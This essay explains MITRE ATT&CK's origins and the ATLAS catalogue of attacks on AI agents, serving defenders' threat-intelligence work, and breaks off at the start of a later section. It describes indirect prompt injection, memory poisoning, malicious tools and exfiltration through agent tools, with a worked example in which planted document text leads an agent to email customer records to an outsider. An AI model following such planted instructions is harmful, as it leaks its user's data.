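# Shared taxonomies of attack tactics against AI agents, and what threat intelligence practice teaches about them

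## How defenders came to share a list of attacker tactics

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour against computer networks, phones and industrial systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, started it in 2013 and offers it for free. The catalogue sorts behaviour by purpose, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and lists the methods attackers use for each. It has become defenders' standard vocabulary. Ferazza and Blasco Alis (2022), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, note that large security firms such as CrowdStrike and Kaspersky use its terms to report their findings, and that government agencies use them in their warnings.

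Several organisations are now drawing up similar catalogues for attacks on AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Some people would add entries to MITRE's existing catalogues, which include ATLAS, a companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Others think agents differ enough from ordinary networks to need their own catalogue. Sceptics think such catalogues mostly encourage box-ticking. All three groups argue from ATT&CK's record, so it helps to know what problem ATT&CK solved and how it works.

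### Indicators and behaviour

Threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks computer systems and how, gathered so that defenders can act on it. Its simplest form is the indicator of compromise, an observable trace of an attacker. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the usual examples: the network addresses that malicious software contacts, the domain names that point to those addresses, and file hashes. A hash is a short string, calculated from a file's contents, that identifies the file. A defender who finds a malicious file can send its hash to a thousand other organisations the same afternoon, and their firewalls can then block the file.

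The fingerprint matches only one exact file, so an attacker who recompiles the program gets a new hash, and the thousand firewalls let the new version through.

David Bianco, a security analyst, turned this observation into a ranking in 2013 and called it the Pyramid of Pain. The pyramid orders indicators by how hard it is for an attacker to change what produced them. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2014), a set of conference slides, puts hashes at the bottom. Network addresses come next, since an attacker can hide behind a proxy, and then domain names, which have to be registered and usually paid for. Above those are artefacts, the traces that an attack leaves on a machine or in network traffic, such as an unusual file or a misspelt browser name, which attackers do not always control. Then come the attacker's tools, and at the top the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs),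 which together make up a way of working.

Bianco argues for the top level on the grounds that TTPs reflect an attacker's training. Retraining a team is slow and expensive, so a defender who can recognise how the attackers work forces them to ask whether the target is worth it. The supporting evidence is a story from practice, in which an incident response team kept meeting the same attack tool for more than a year. The attackers kept changing how the tool communicated over the network, which was easy because a detachable front end handled the communication. Eventually the team noticed that the back end, which never changed, produced a distinctive signal, and from then on they could detect the tool reliably with any front end.

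The story is a good one, but it concerns a tool, which is one level below the top of the pyramid, and nobody in it measured what the attackers spent. The ranking is a practitioner's judgement that other practitioners have found convincing. MITRE's own researchers have built on it in *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), which starts from the premise that detection higher up the pyramid puts a greater burden on the adversary and offers a methodology for detecting attacks there.

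The higher levels of the pyramid are difficult for defenders as well as attackers. A matching hash is close to proof that the malicious file is present, whereas a pattern of behaviour may turn out to be an administrator doing their job. Paine and colleagues therefore label the top of the pyramid less fragile but also less precise. Behaviour is also harder to discover. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015), from Sqrrl, where Bianco then worked, notes that analysts can recognise TTPs only after piecing together the story of an attack, which they don't need to do for a hash.

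In January 2023 AlienVault, an open community for sharing threat intelligence, held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, some 27,000 families of malicious software and 631 groups, which Paine and colleagues treat as combinations of TTPs. Domain names don't fit this decline. There were nearly 65 million, perhaps because some malicious software generates new ones automatically. No person can read through five million hashes, but people can discuss, teach and maintain a list of a few hundred ways of working.

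### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

Before ATT&CK, the best-known way to describe attacker behaviour came from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020) borrowed the military term "kill chain" for the stages of an intrusion. The online copy is dated 2020, but the work is about ten years older and draws on intrusions that the company's incident team saw between 2004 and 2010.

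Their chain has seven phases. The attacker researches a target (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF (weaponization), and gets it to the victim (delivery). The code runs (exploitation) and sets up a hidden way back in (installation). The infected machine then contacts a server the attacker controls (command and control). The attacker can pursue their goal, usually stealing data, only after these six phases (actions on objectives).

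The model became popular through the argument that a defender can stop an attack by breaking any one phase, because the attacker has to get through them all. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same attacker over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover that the attacker has a zero-day exploit, a way of using a software flaw for which no fix yet exists. In March the attacker returns with the same exploit but new packaging and delivery, which get past the December defences, but a mitigation at another phase still stops the attack. By June the defenders have protections at every phase from weaponization to command and control. They succeed because attackers reuse tools and infrastructure that would be uneconomic to rebuild each time, and each reused piece gives defenders something to recognise.

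Hutchins and colleagues also drew a table with the seven phases down the side and six kinds of defensive action across the top, such as detecting an attack or deceiving the attacker. Defenders write their protections into the cells and look for empty ones. The filled-in table resembles an ATT&CK matrix with its cells coloured in.

But seven phases are very coarse. An analyst who knows that an attacker reached the installation phase still doesn't know what to look for on the machine, or how this attacker's methods differ from the last one's. So defenders needed a list of individual actions.

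### The Fort Meade experiment

MITRE's list grew out of a research project called the Fort Meade Experiment, or FMX, after the Maryland site where the staff worked. The project began in 2010 on the assumption that some attackers will always get in, so defenders need to notice them quickly. As evidence, *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) cites the security firm FireEye's finding that organisations which discovered a breach in 2015 had taken a median of 146 days to do so. Indicators were little help against such intruders, who could change their domains and addresses every few days, encrypt their traffic and test their malware against antivirus products before using it.

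The researchers put sensors on a section of MITRE's own working corporate network, about 250 machines. They then held what they called cyber games, in which a red team attacked and a blue team tried to detect the attack from the sensor data. Ordinary employees went on using the network, which supplied the background noise that makes real detection hard.

Adam Pennington, who leads the ATT&CK project, describes one of these exercises from 2013 in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. Observers, known as the white team, noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers. They asked the red team to change its methods but found that they had no common language to explain what they wanted. So the white team went to records of actual attacks, and both sides planned their operations around those. The exercise produced a basic Excel spreadsheet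 of intrusion techniques.

The red team used the spreadsheet to write scenarios and the blue team used it to score its own detection, according to the project's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which MITRE revised in 2020. FMX's question was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?", and answering it required a list of the documented behaviour. MITRE finished the first ATT&CK model in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Versions for Mac and Linux, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems followed.

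Pennington adds that behaviours ATT&CK recorded a decade ago still turn up today, even though the software, the addresses and the people behind them have changed. That fits Bianco's ranking, but Pennington heads the ATT&CK project and so is not a neutral source.

### Coding an intrusion

ATT&CK describes an attack at four levels. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action (the attacker's goal at that moment) and a technique as the "how". A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. A procedure is the way a particular attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique in a real case. The ATT&CK matrix lists techniques in columns, one for each tactic.

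Coding an intrusion means reading a report and assigning labels to each action. In a 2017 paper, Strom and colleagues do this for a hypothetical campaign assembled from methods that public reports attribute to real attackers. The campaign begins with an email whose attachment poses as a PDF and installs a remote-access program. The table below lists some of the actions that follow, with the labels used at the time.

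| What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a Windows service to keep a presence on the machine | Persistence | New Service |
| Gives the service a name that looks like part of the system | Defense Evasion | Masquerading |
| Looks up which accounts exist | Discovery | Account Discovery |
| Copies stored login credentials | Credential Access | Credential Dumping |
| Reaches other computers through shared administrative folders | Lateral Movement | Windows Admin Shares |
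| Gathers interesting documents in one place | Collection | Data Staged |
| Encrypts the bundle | Exfiltration | Data Encrypted |
| Sends it out inside ordinary-looking web traffic | Command and Control | Standard Application Layer Protocol |

The full campaign has 28 labels. The opening email has none, because ATT&CK at the time covered only what happens after the break-in. The last row describes sending stolen documents out but isn't labelled as exfiltration, presumably because the technique describes the channel, which attackers also use to control their software. Choosing labels can take judgement even in a simple, invented case like this one.

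This example follows the credential row through all four levels, using the names that ATT&CK adopted in 2020. The tactic is Credential Access. The technique is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying login secrets out of the operating system. One of its sub-techniques, LSASS Memory, narrows this to the Windows process that holds such secrets while people are logged in. A procedure would be the hacking group APT28 using the program Mimikatz to take credentials from that process. One procedure can also span several entries. If the attacker runs a script that injects code into the process to reach the credentials, an analyst should record the scripting, the injection and the theft separately.

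These definitions matter because people use the same words differently. Bianco's slides from 2014 also split an example into tactic, technique and procedure, but the tactic there is to bundle files into an encrypted archive and move them to the point where they will leave the network. In ATT&CK that is roughly a technique, Data Staged, under the tactic of Collection, so two analysts could both say "tactic" and mean things one level apart.

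Classifying an action depends as much on the intruder's purpose as on the action itself. Deleting files to cover tracks counts as removing indicators, which the 2020 revision of the design paper places under Defense Evasion. The same keystrokes might instead serve to hurt the victim by destroying data, which belongs under Impact, a tactic that MITRE added in 2019 when ransomware and sabotage had become too common to leave out. A technique can also belong to several tactics at once, because attackers use the same method for different ends. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them.

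Strom and colleagues also tell analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique the report does not mention, unless the attack could not have happened any other way.

### What an entry links to, and how it gets in

Each technique has an identifier and its own page, which links to records of groups, software and mitigations. Groups are named attackers such as APT28. Software includes malicious programs and legitimate tools that attackers use. Mitigations are types of protection that can stop the technique from working, and they never name a commercial product. Each link to a group or piece of software comes with a short description of the procedure and a reference to the public report behind it, so readers can check it.

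In October 2025 MITRE replaced the brief detection notes on ATT&CK's technique pages with structured detection strategies and analytics (Cybersecurity Help, *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*, 2025). An analytic is a rule for identifying an attacker's behaviour in logs and sensor data.

A defender can follow these links from any starting point. For example, APT28 is linked to Mimikatz, which is linked to OS Credential Dumping, which is linked to a mitigation called Credential Access Protection. Ferazza and Blasco Alis think ATT&CK is closer to an ontology than to a taxonomy because it specifies how things relate as well as classifying them. MITRE publishes all of ATT&CK in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence between machines. A STIX file is plain structured text, so one organisation's software can read the technique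 labels in another's report without anyone retyping them.

Version 20 of ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, with links to 178 groups, 842 pieces of software, 44 mitigations and 703 detection strategies. Separate matrices for phones and industrial systems have 78 techniques each. ATT&CK has grown since 2015, but in 2020 MITRE cut the enterprise techniques from 266 to 156 and moved much of the detail into sub-techniques, according to its *Updates* (2020).

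A rule about evidence keeps the list from growing without limit. Entries are supposed to rest on what attackers have done, not just on what someone can imagine. The rule is less strict than people sometimes suggest. Strom and colleagues write that the content is "largely drawn from publicly reported incidents", but they also include techniques that security researchers have published and no attacker has yet been caught using, if attackers seem likely to adopt them. They reason that most incidents never become public, so a strict rule would leave out much of what attackers do. In practice, "observed" can mean that a public report exists, that a private one does, or that the curators think attackers are likely to use the technique.

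Being real and common doesn't guarantee a method its own entry either. The design paper gives two examples. Process injection, in which an attacker hides code inside a harmless running program, got its own technique with several sub-techniques, because many groups use it and defenders need distinct data to detect it. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, is one of the most common flaws on the web, but it did not get an entry. MITRE treats it as one more way of exploiting internet-facing software, since its variants do not call for fundamentally different detection or fixes. A separate entry has to help defenders do something differently, which seems the right test for a list that exists for them.

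Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is limited in fields with little evidence about attackers, either because nobody collects it or because nobody has attacked yet. They expect a model of such a field to rely heavily on theory and red-team findings. They consider such a model legitimate and potentially useful, but would not call it ATT&CK. Their example is building automation, the systems that run a building's heating or doors. Any catalogue of attacks on a young technology starts with a similar lack of evidence.

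### What defenders do with it

MITRE's *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (2021) covers four uses, starting with threat intelligence. Once analysts have labeled their reports with ATT&CK techniques, they can compare attackers or find techniques that many attackers share. The AI company Anthropic did this with 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found activity under all 14 tactics then in the enterprise matrix. In those cases AI was the attackers' tool, not their target, and the accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose ones with enough detail to label. The labels can't identify a culprit, because many groups use the same techniques, and Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack on the basis of techniques alone.

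FMX built the list for detection. The team picks a behaviour from the matrix, works out which data would reveal it and writes an analytic. A red team then carries out the behaviour on the network, the blue team checks whether the analytic caught it, and they revise. Because the analytic looks for a behaviour, it may work against a tool nobody has seen before.

In adversary emulation, the red team imitates a particular group of attackers, using the methods the catalogue records for that group. In ordinary red teaming, the testers pursue an objective by any route they can find. A failed defence is more informative in emulation because it shows that a known group's known method would have worked.

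The last use is gap assessment, which MITRE calls assessment and engineering. Defenders mark which techniques in the matrix they could detect or prevent, and the blanks help them decide what to buy or build next. They can compare security products the same way. Strom and colleagues say covering every technique is unrealistic and advise against treating the matrix as a checklist.

### AI agents and a running example

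An AI agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to search a folder or send an email. Many agents also have a memory, which is text the system saves in one session and gives the model in later ones. Developers often connect tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside services, so an agent can use a tool written by people its owner has never met.

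The characteristic attack on such systems is indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the user's request and the content both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or to its owner's network.

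Suppose an office worker has an agent that reads incoming documents, keeps notes between sessions and can send email. An outsider wants the firm's customer records, and the attack takes four steps.

1. The agent reads a document in which the outsider has planted instructions.
2. It saves those instructions to its memory, as if they were the worker's own standing wishes.
3. In a later session, with the document long since closed, it retrieves the instructions and acts on them.
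4. It collects customer records and sends them to the outsider through its email tool.

The intrusion in the 2017 paper also ended in stolen documents, but there the attacker brought in a remote-access program and went from machine to machine. This attack uses no malicious program that a defender could hash. The document can be hashed, but its hash changes as soon as the outsider rewords a sentence, and the receiving email address is just as easy to replace. Security people call it "living off the land" when an intruder uses the legitimate software already on a machine, and this attack uses nothing else. The agent reads, takes notes and sends email, all of which it does every day for good reasons. A defender therefore has to recognise the sequence in which text from a stranger becomes a stored instruction that later leads the agent to send data out. Those two steps may be weeks apart, in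 the logs of different sessions.

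## The case for extending MITRE's matrices to AI agents

Supporters of extending MITRE's catalogues think defenders can describe this attack with the same kind of entries they use for ordinary intrusions. These supporters include MITRE, companies in its Center for Threat-Informed Defense research group, and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

The case for extending MITRE's matrices starts from what security teams already use. When MITRE (2026) set up an advisory council for ATT&CK, it cited a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK critical or very important to their security operations. Teams have developed software and working habits around ATT&CK, and ATLAS, MITRE's matrix for attacks on AI systems, is meant to fit into them. MITRE made the ATLAS Navigator, a web page for annotating the matrix, from a copy of ATT&CK's own, and it also publishes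 ATLAS in STIX. Customers may hardly notice the extension. According to ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*, the company moved its threat intelligence platform from ATLAS 4.9.1 to 5.5.0 in a routine update that added twelve techniques.

The other reason to extend the matrices is that attacks on agents overlap with ordinary intrusions, in both directions. ATLAS has an entry for stealing session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a person logged in to a website. Stealing an administrator's cookie is routine, but it may let an intruder open the control panel of the firm's agent and change its settings. In the other direction, the SesameOp backdoor on a victim's system received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a programming interface for building AI assistants, so the commands blended in with legitimate AI traffic. Zenity contributed the ATLAS case study of SesameOp,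 working from published research. If agents had a separate vocabulary, an analyst would need two vocabularies to describe each of these intrusions.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, write that traditional security models remain essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* makes the same point about ATT&CK specifically. Their remedy is ATLAS, a companion catalogue in the same format as ATT&CK.

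The software consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Sceptics fear that a shared vocabulary would itself lead to the same outcome. Thoughtworks gives no figures and lists ATLAS under "Assess", so its claim is a fairly cautious impression from consulting work.

### From machine learning models to agents

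ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a list of attacks on machine learning. MITRE (2021) relaunched it under its present name the following June, with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came directly from ATT&CK. The early entries concern models more than the software around them. They describe how to make a classifier miss something, copy a model by querying it, or poison its training data.

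MITRE first covered language models in the autumn of 2023, when it added entries for prompt injection and for LLM Plugin Compromise, in which attackers use the add-ons connected to a chatbot. Intelligence Community News' *MITRE and Microsoft team up to address generative AI risks* (2023) reported the wider effort that November. In September 2025 MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, which reflects fairly well how the subject had moved from chatbots to agents.

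That September release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By May 2026, ATLAS had 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of MITRE's data file in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*. It gained about as many techniques in those eight months (35) as in the previous four years (36). Cunningham and Dotter credit much of the recent growth to Secure AI, a project the Center started in 2024, which contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, largely on agents and language models.

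Other published counts are higher. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (August 2026) gives 170 techniques, probably because it includes sub-techniques. The identifiers run up to AML.T0115 in the July 2026 release, but they can't be used to work out the total because MITRE retires numbers when it merges entries.

In that release, which MITRE (2026) publishes as a single data file, 14 of the 16 tactics link to an ATT&CK tactic. The two exceptions are AI Model Access, which covers getting any kind of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on a model, for instance by training a stand-in to practise on. The release labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or ordinary enterprise systems). Some techniques also link to an ATT&CK counterpart.

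### What the agent techniques describe

Most of the agent entries came in two batches, one in autumn 2025 and one spread over the first seven months of 2026. All but a few of the entries fall into five kinds of activity.

An attacker may begin by finding out what an agent can do. The technique Discover AI Agent Configuration covers reading the agent's settings or asking it which tools it has. Its sub-techniques are divided by what the attacker learns: the data the agent can consult, its tools, the events that trigger it (such as an incoming email), and the places in its code where a model's output can end up running commands. A separate technique, Modify AI Agent Configuration, covers changing the settings. MITRE stresses that a change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration file.

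In AI Agent Context Poisoning, an attacker manipulates the text a model receives before it responds. The attacker can insert instructions into the agent's stored memory, where they affect later sessions, or into a conversation thread, where they last as long as the thread does. Some threads have many participants, so if a company uses an agent in a Slack channel, one malicious message can change how the agent behaves towards everyone else there.

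Three entries deal with stealing credentials, and they differ mainly in where the credentials are. The first covers passwords and access keys in an agent's configuration files, where developers often leave them. The second covers credentials in internal documents that a company has loaded into a database for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model. The third, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, covers credentials in whatever else the agent's tools can reach, including email, code repositories and note-taking apps. An attacker might treat these as one job, but the split seems reasonable because a defender would have to look in different places for each.

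ATLAS includes a technique for stealing data called Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The attacker gets the agent to use a tool that can write or send something, and the stolen data leaves through what looks like a legitimate action, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. In a similar technique, Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker uses the agent's tools to destroy data.

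The last group concerns tools that are themselves malicious. MITRE reworked AI Agent Tool Poisoning in July 2026 and divided it into three categories. Definition and Instructions covers a tool whose description misleads the model. This can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model may read the descriptions of all connected tools together. Implementation covers a tool whose code does something extra, which doesn't have to involve fooling the model. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends each message as requested and silently copies it to the attacker. Runtime Response covers a tool that returns misleading content after the agent calls it. Related entries describe how such tools spread, including the "rug pull", in which someone publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then ships a malicious update.

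The entries outside the main group include AI Agent Clickbait, which covers web pages designed to lure an agent into clicking or copying something, and one for using a victim's agent as a command-and-control channel.

### The running example in ATLAS terms

In the July 2026 release, the attack on the office worker's agent looks like this.

| What happens | ATLAS entry | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
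| The outsider gets the document into the firm | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 |
| The agent reads it and follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AML.T0051.001 |
| The agent saves the instructions to its memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | AML.T0080.000 |
| In a later session, it retrieves them and acts on them | No clear match; perhaps Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | AML.T0094 |
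| It collects customer records | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | AML.T0085.001 |
| It emails them to the outsider | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 |

Much of this fits the example well. The memory entry matches it very closely, and the exfiltration entry lists sending emails as its first variant. ATLAS also covers the first step of the attack, which had no label in the 2017 version of ATT&CK.

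The opening label depends on how the document arrived, though. MITRE counts email and shared document systems as public-facing applications, so a document sent by email belongs under AML.T0093. If the outsider tampered with a file in a source the agent's tools use, the label is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). If the agent fetched the text from the outsider's own website, it may be Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). MITRE spelled out these boundaries in July, but it also says the first two labels can apply together. An analyst with only the agent's logs might not know how the document arrived.

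Retrieval is harder to classify. The memory entry already mentions effects on future sessions, so a strict analyst could leave the fourth row unlabeled. Another option is Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, but it covers instructions that wait for a future event "in order to evade detection or bypass controls", and the outsider may not have intended either. A third is the Triggered form of prompt injection, which a user's action or some event sets off. Careful analysts could reasonably choose any of the three. This gap is a problem because a defender still has a chance to stop the theft in the later session.

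AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) applies whenever an attacker gets an agent to use its tools, so it arguably covers reading and sending the records just as well as the more specific entries do. Analysts will disagree about whether to add it, so their totals for the same attack will differ.

Some definitions are also dated. ATLAS describes the Exfiltration tactic as stealing "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system". Customer records are neither, although the longer description includes stealing data from a network more broadly. Execution is defined as running malicious code, but the outsider's instructions are plain sentences. Most analysts won't take this wording literally, but a newcomer might.

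None of the six entries in the table links to an ATT&CK technique, which is the most serious problem for the argument about a single vocabulary. ATLAS does link Phishing, Masquerading and OS Credential Dumping to ATT&CK, but MITRE carried those entries over from ATT&CK. The two catalogues are therefore mostly unconnected where agents bring something new. A team that wants to relate the agent's email to ATT&CK's exfiltration techniques has to make that connection itself.

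The list of labels also doesn't show how the steps depend on one another. For example, it doesn't record that the stored instruction came from a stranger's document. MITRE has a way of drawing attacks as connected steps, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) used it for incidents involving an open-source agent.

Suppose the outsider publishes a malicious email tool instead of using the document, and the worker installs it. Publishing the tool is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0115.002). Its arrival at the firm is a supply chain compromise, which MITRE labels AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005). When the worker's agent uses it, Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) applies, and the tool's hidden behaviour falls under AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). Each label describes a different moment, and ATT&CK would separate them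 in much the same way, but one tool still accounts for four techniques before it has stolen anything.

MITRE has also been slow to link attacks on AI agents to defences. Its D3FEND catalogue lists defensive measures and connects them to attacks through the files, processes and other digital objects that both involve. The D3FEND page for MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* has an invitation to contribute such objects but does not list any.

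### What counts as evidence

ATT&CK's entries come mostly from reported incidents, though it also allows methods that attackers seem likely to adopt. Few attacks on agents have become public, so ATLAS accepts weaker evidence, and since September 2025 it has given each technique one of three maturity levels. A feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and a demonstrated one has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. Attackers have used a realized technique in a real incident.

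This is more honest than a single list that mixes all three, and the ATLAS website now has a filter for it. It is also slightly at odds with MITRE's fact sheet, which describes ATLAS as based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations, because "feasible" is a lower standard. Under ATT&CK's own design paper, a model built largely on theory would not be called ATT&CK, so a separate catalogue was the right place for these techniques.

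The labels show that much of the agent material comes from researchers. Zenity and MITRE added 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques in autumn 2025. In the July 2026 data, 13 of them are demonstrated and one, exfiltration by tool call, is realized. Of the five that Zenity highlighted in early 2026, two are realized (SesameOp's use of an AI service for command and control, and data destruction through an agent's tools), two are demonstrated, and one, poisoning the data that a tool retrieves, is only feasible.

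ATLAS rates prompt injection as a whole, and its direct form, as realized, but it rates the indirect form, which drives the running example, as demonstrated. So as of July 2026, MITRE did not yet recognize the characteristic attack on agents as one that real attackers had used. The rating may reflect reporting as much as attackers' behavior, since victims keep many incidents private and someone at MITRE has to update the field.

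MITRE also assigns maturity levels to individual techniques, not to sequences of them. In the running example, the last step is rated "realized", but the steps leading up to it are at most "demonstrated". In the real theft that MITRE describes in its entry on agent tools, a poisoned MCP server took users' private data without anyone planting a document. The "realized" label on the final step therefore doesn't show that attackers have carried out the whole chain. It also doesn't show how often attackers use the technique, since a single incident is enough for that rating.

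MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, whereas ATT&CK's last two major versions came out in April and October. The faster schedule suits a field where new kinds of tool appear between ATT&CK releases, but it leaves less time for checking. In the July data, the entry on using stolen session cookies refers readers to AML.T0103 for the theft itself, but that identifier belongs to Deploy AI Agent. The correct one is AML.T0113. A person would spot the mistake at once, but software that follows identifiers would link to the wrong entry.

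### Who writes the entries

Zenity's part in ATLAS began in October 2024, when it launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, a catalogue built on ATLAS and open to outside contributors. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the first transfer to MITRE, of eight techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study. In the case study, an outsider manipulates Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, so that an employee who asks for a supplier's bank details gets the attacker's details instead, apparently backed by a genuine file. The 14 agent entries followed in autumn 2025 and, according to Zenity, draw on its own research and other published work.

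One reason for suspicion is that Zenity sells protection for AI agents and has also helped decide which attacks on agents appear in ATLAS, the catalogue that buyers consult. On its page about the early 2026 update, Zenity tells security leaders that "framework alignment is becoming a procurement signal" and suggests measuring maturity partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques that a company monitors. Because Zenity helps write the list, it is well placed to score highly against it.

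It is harder to show that vendors' influence has distorted ATLAS. MITRE rates 18 of the 19 entries from autumn 2025 and early 2026 as demonstrated or realized, so nearly all of them have worked on at least a realistic system. But the technique records cite an outside source for only one of the 19, so the ratings are hard to check from the records alone. Excluding vendors would also exclude many of the people who study these attacks, since vendors see customers' systems and academics mostly don't. Vendors' influence is more likely to show in how finely ATLAS divides techniques. The Copilot case study contributed to a batch that included four separate techniques for RAG systems: finding out which sources a system indexes, writing content for it to retrieve, poisoning the index and inserting false entries. It isn't obvious that all four would pass the test that kept SQL injection out of ATT&CK,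 and a vendor that had just demonstrated them would have little reason to apply that test strictly.

Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for their work on Secure AI. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products, but five are banks and another is a hospital group, HCA Healthcare. Companies that buy security products have their own reasons to want a usable list, and they have no product to promote with it. The Center has also made it easier for anyone to propose techniques and case studies.

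MITRE announced the ATT&CK Advisory Council, its most formal answer to questions about stewardship, on 25 February 2026. MITRE calls the council independent and has asked it to advise on matters including strategy, content, quality standards and transparency. The council has no governing authority. MITRE will consider its recommendations but make the decisions itself, so neither the council nor any vendor on it can add an entry or block one.

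The council has another weakness as a check on vendors. Six of its twelve members work for companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. Two more are from MITRE, and the other four are from JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Purdue University. The announcement concerns ATT&CK and does not mention ATLAS, where evidence is thinner and a single contributor can shape a whole group of entries.

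MITRE's better protection is its open record. It is a non-profit that sells nothing based on the list, the data is public, and the maturity field shows when an entry rests only on a demonstration. A sceptical buyer can filter for realized techniques, but can't easily see who proposed an entry, because the technique records in the data file have no field for it.

### AI techniques in ATT&CK itself

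Until recently, MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue broadly covered attackers' use of AI, while its ATLAS catalogue covered attacks on AI systems. The 2024 version of ATT&CK described attackers obtaining language models to help with research, scripts and social engineering, and the April 2026 version covered attackers querying public AI services.

Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, overlaps with ATLAS. According to MITRE's release notes, it adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the enterprise matrix, along with a campaign record for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The Japanese trade report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions. ATLAS already had entries for both.

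ATLAS had also been including techniques that would belong in ATT&CK under the old division. One is deepfake-assisted phishing, which targets a person and uses AI only as the means. Another is the use of a language model to write malicious commands during an attack. The entry for that technique cites malware from APT28, a group that ATT&CK has tracked for years.

The release notes for version 20 give no rule for whether an attack on an agent belongs in ATLAS or ATT&CK. A sensible rule would be for ATLAS to collect techniques early, while the evidence is still experimental, and for ATT&CK to add them once attackers use them against ordinary organisations. The two additions that 三村 names, prompt injection and exfiltration by tool call, fit this pattern, since ATLAS already rated both as realized in July. Memory poisoning, which had only been demonstrated, is missing from the summary. Two cases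 are weak evidence, though, and MITRE may have had other reasons.

If techniques move up this way, somebody has to keep ATT&CK and ATLAS aligned, and they have already diverged once. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that the old identifier, TA0005, now belongs to a narrower tactic called Stealth, while attacks that disable security tools moved to a new tactic. Three months later ATLAS still had a Defense Evasion tactic linked to TA0005.

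An analyst who records the attack on the worker's agent using only ATT&CK can now label the injection at the start and the theft at the end but, if 三村's list is complete, not the poisoned memory that connects them. ATLAS covers the memory but doesn't give the analyst links to ATT&CK. Using both gives the fullest account, but the injection and the theft each get two identifiers, which each team will have to match by hand until MITRE publishes the links.

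## The case for taxonomies built specifically for agents

MITRE could fill many of the gaps in ATLAS by adding entries and links, but some researchers and companies think the matrix format itself is a problem. Each cell of a MITRE matrix describes something an attacker does, and in the attack on the office worker's agent, the attacker does very little after planting the document. The agent carries out the remaining steps using its own permissions.

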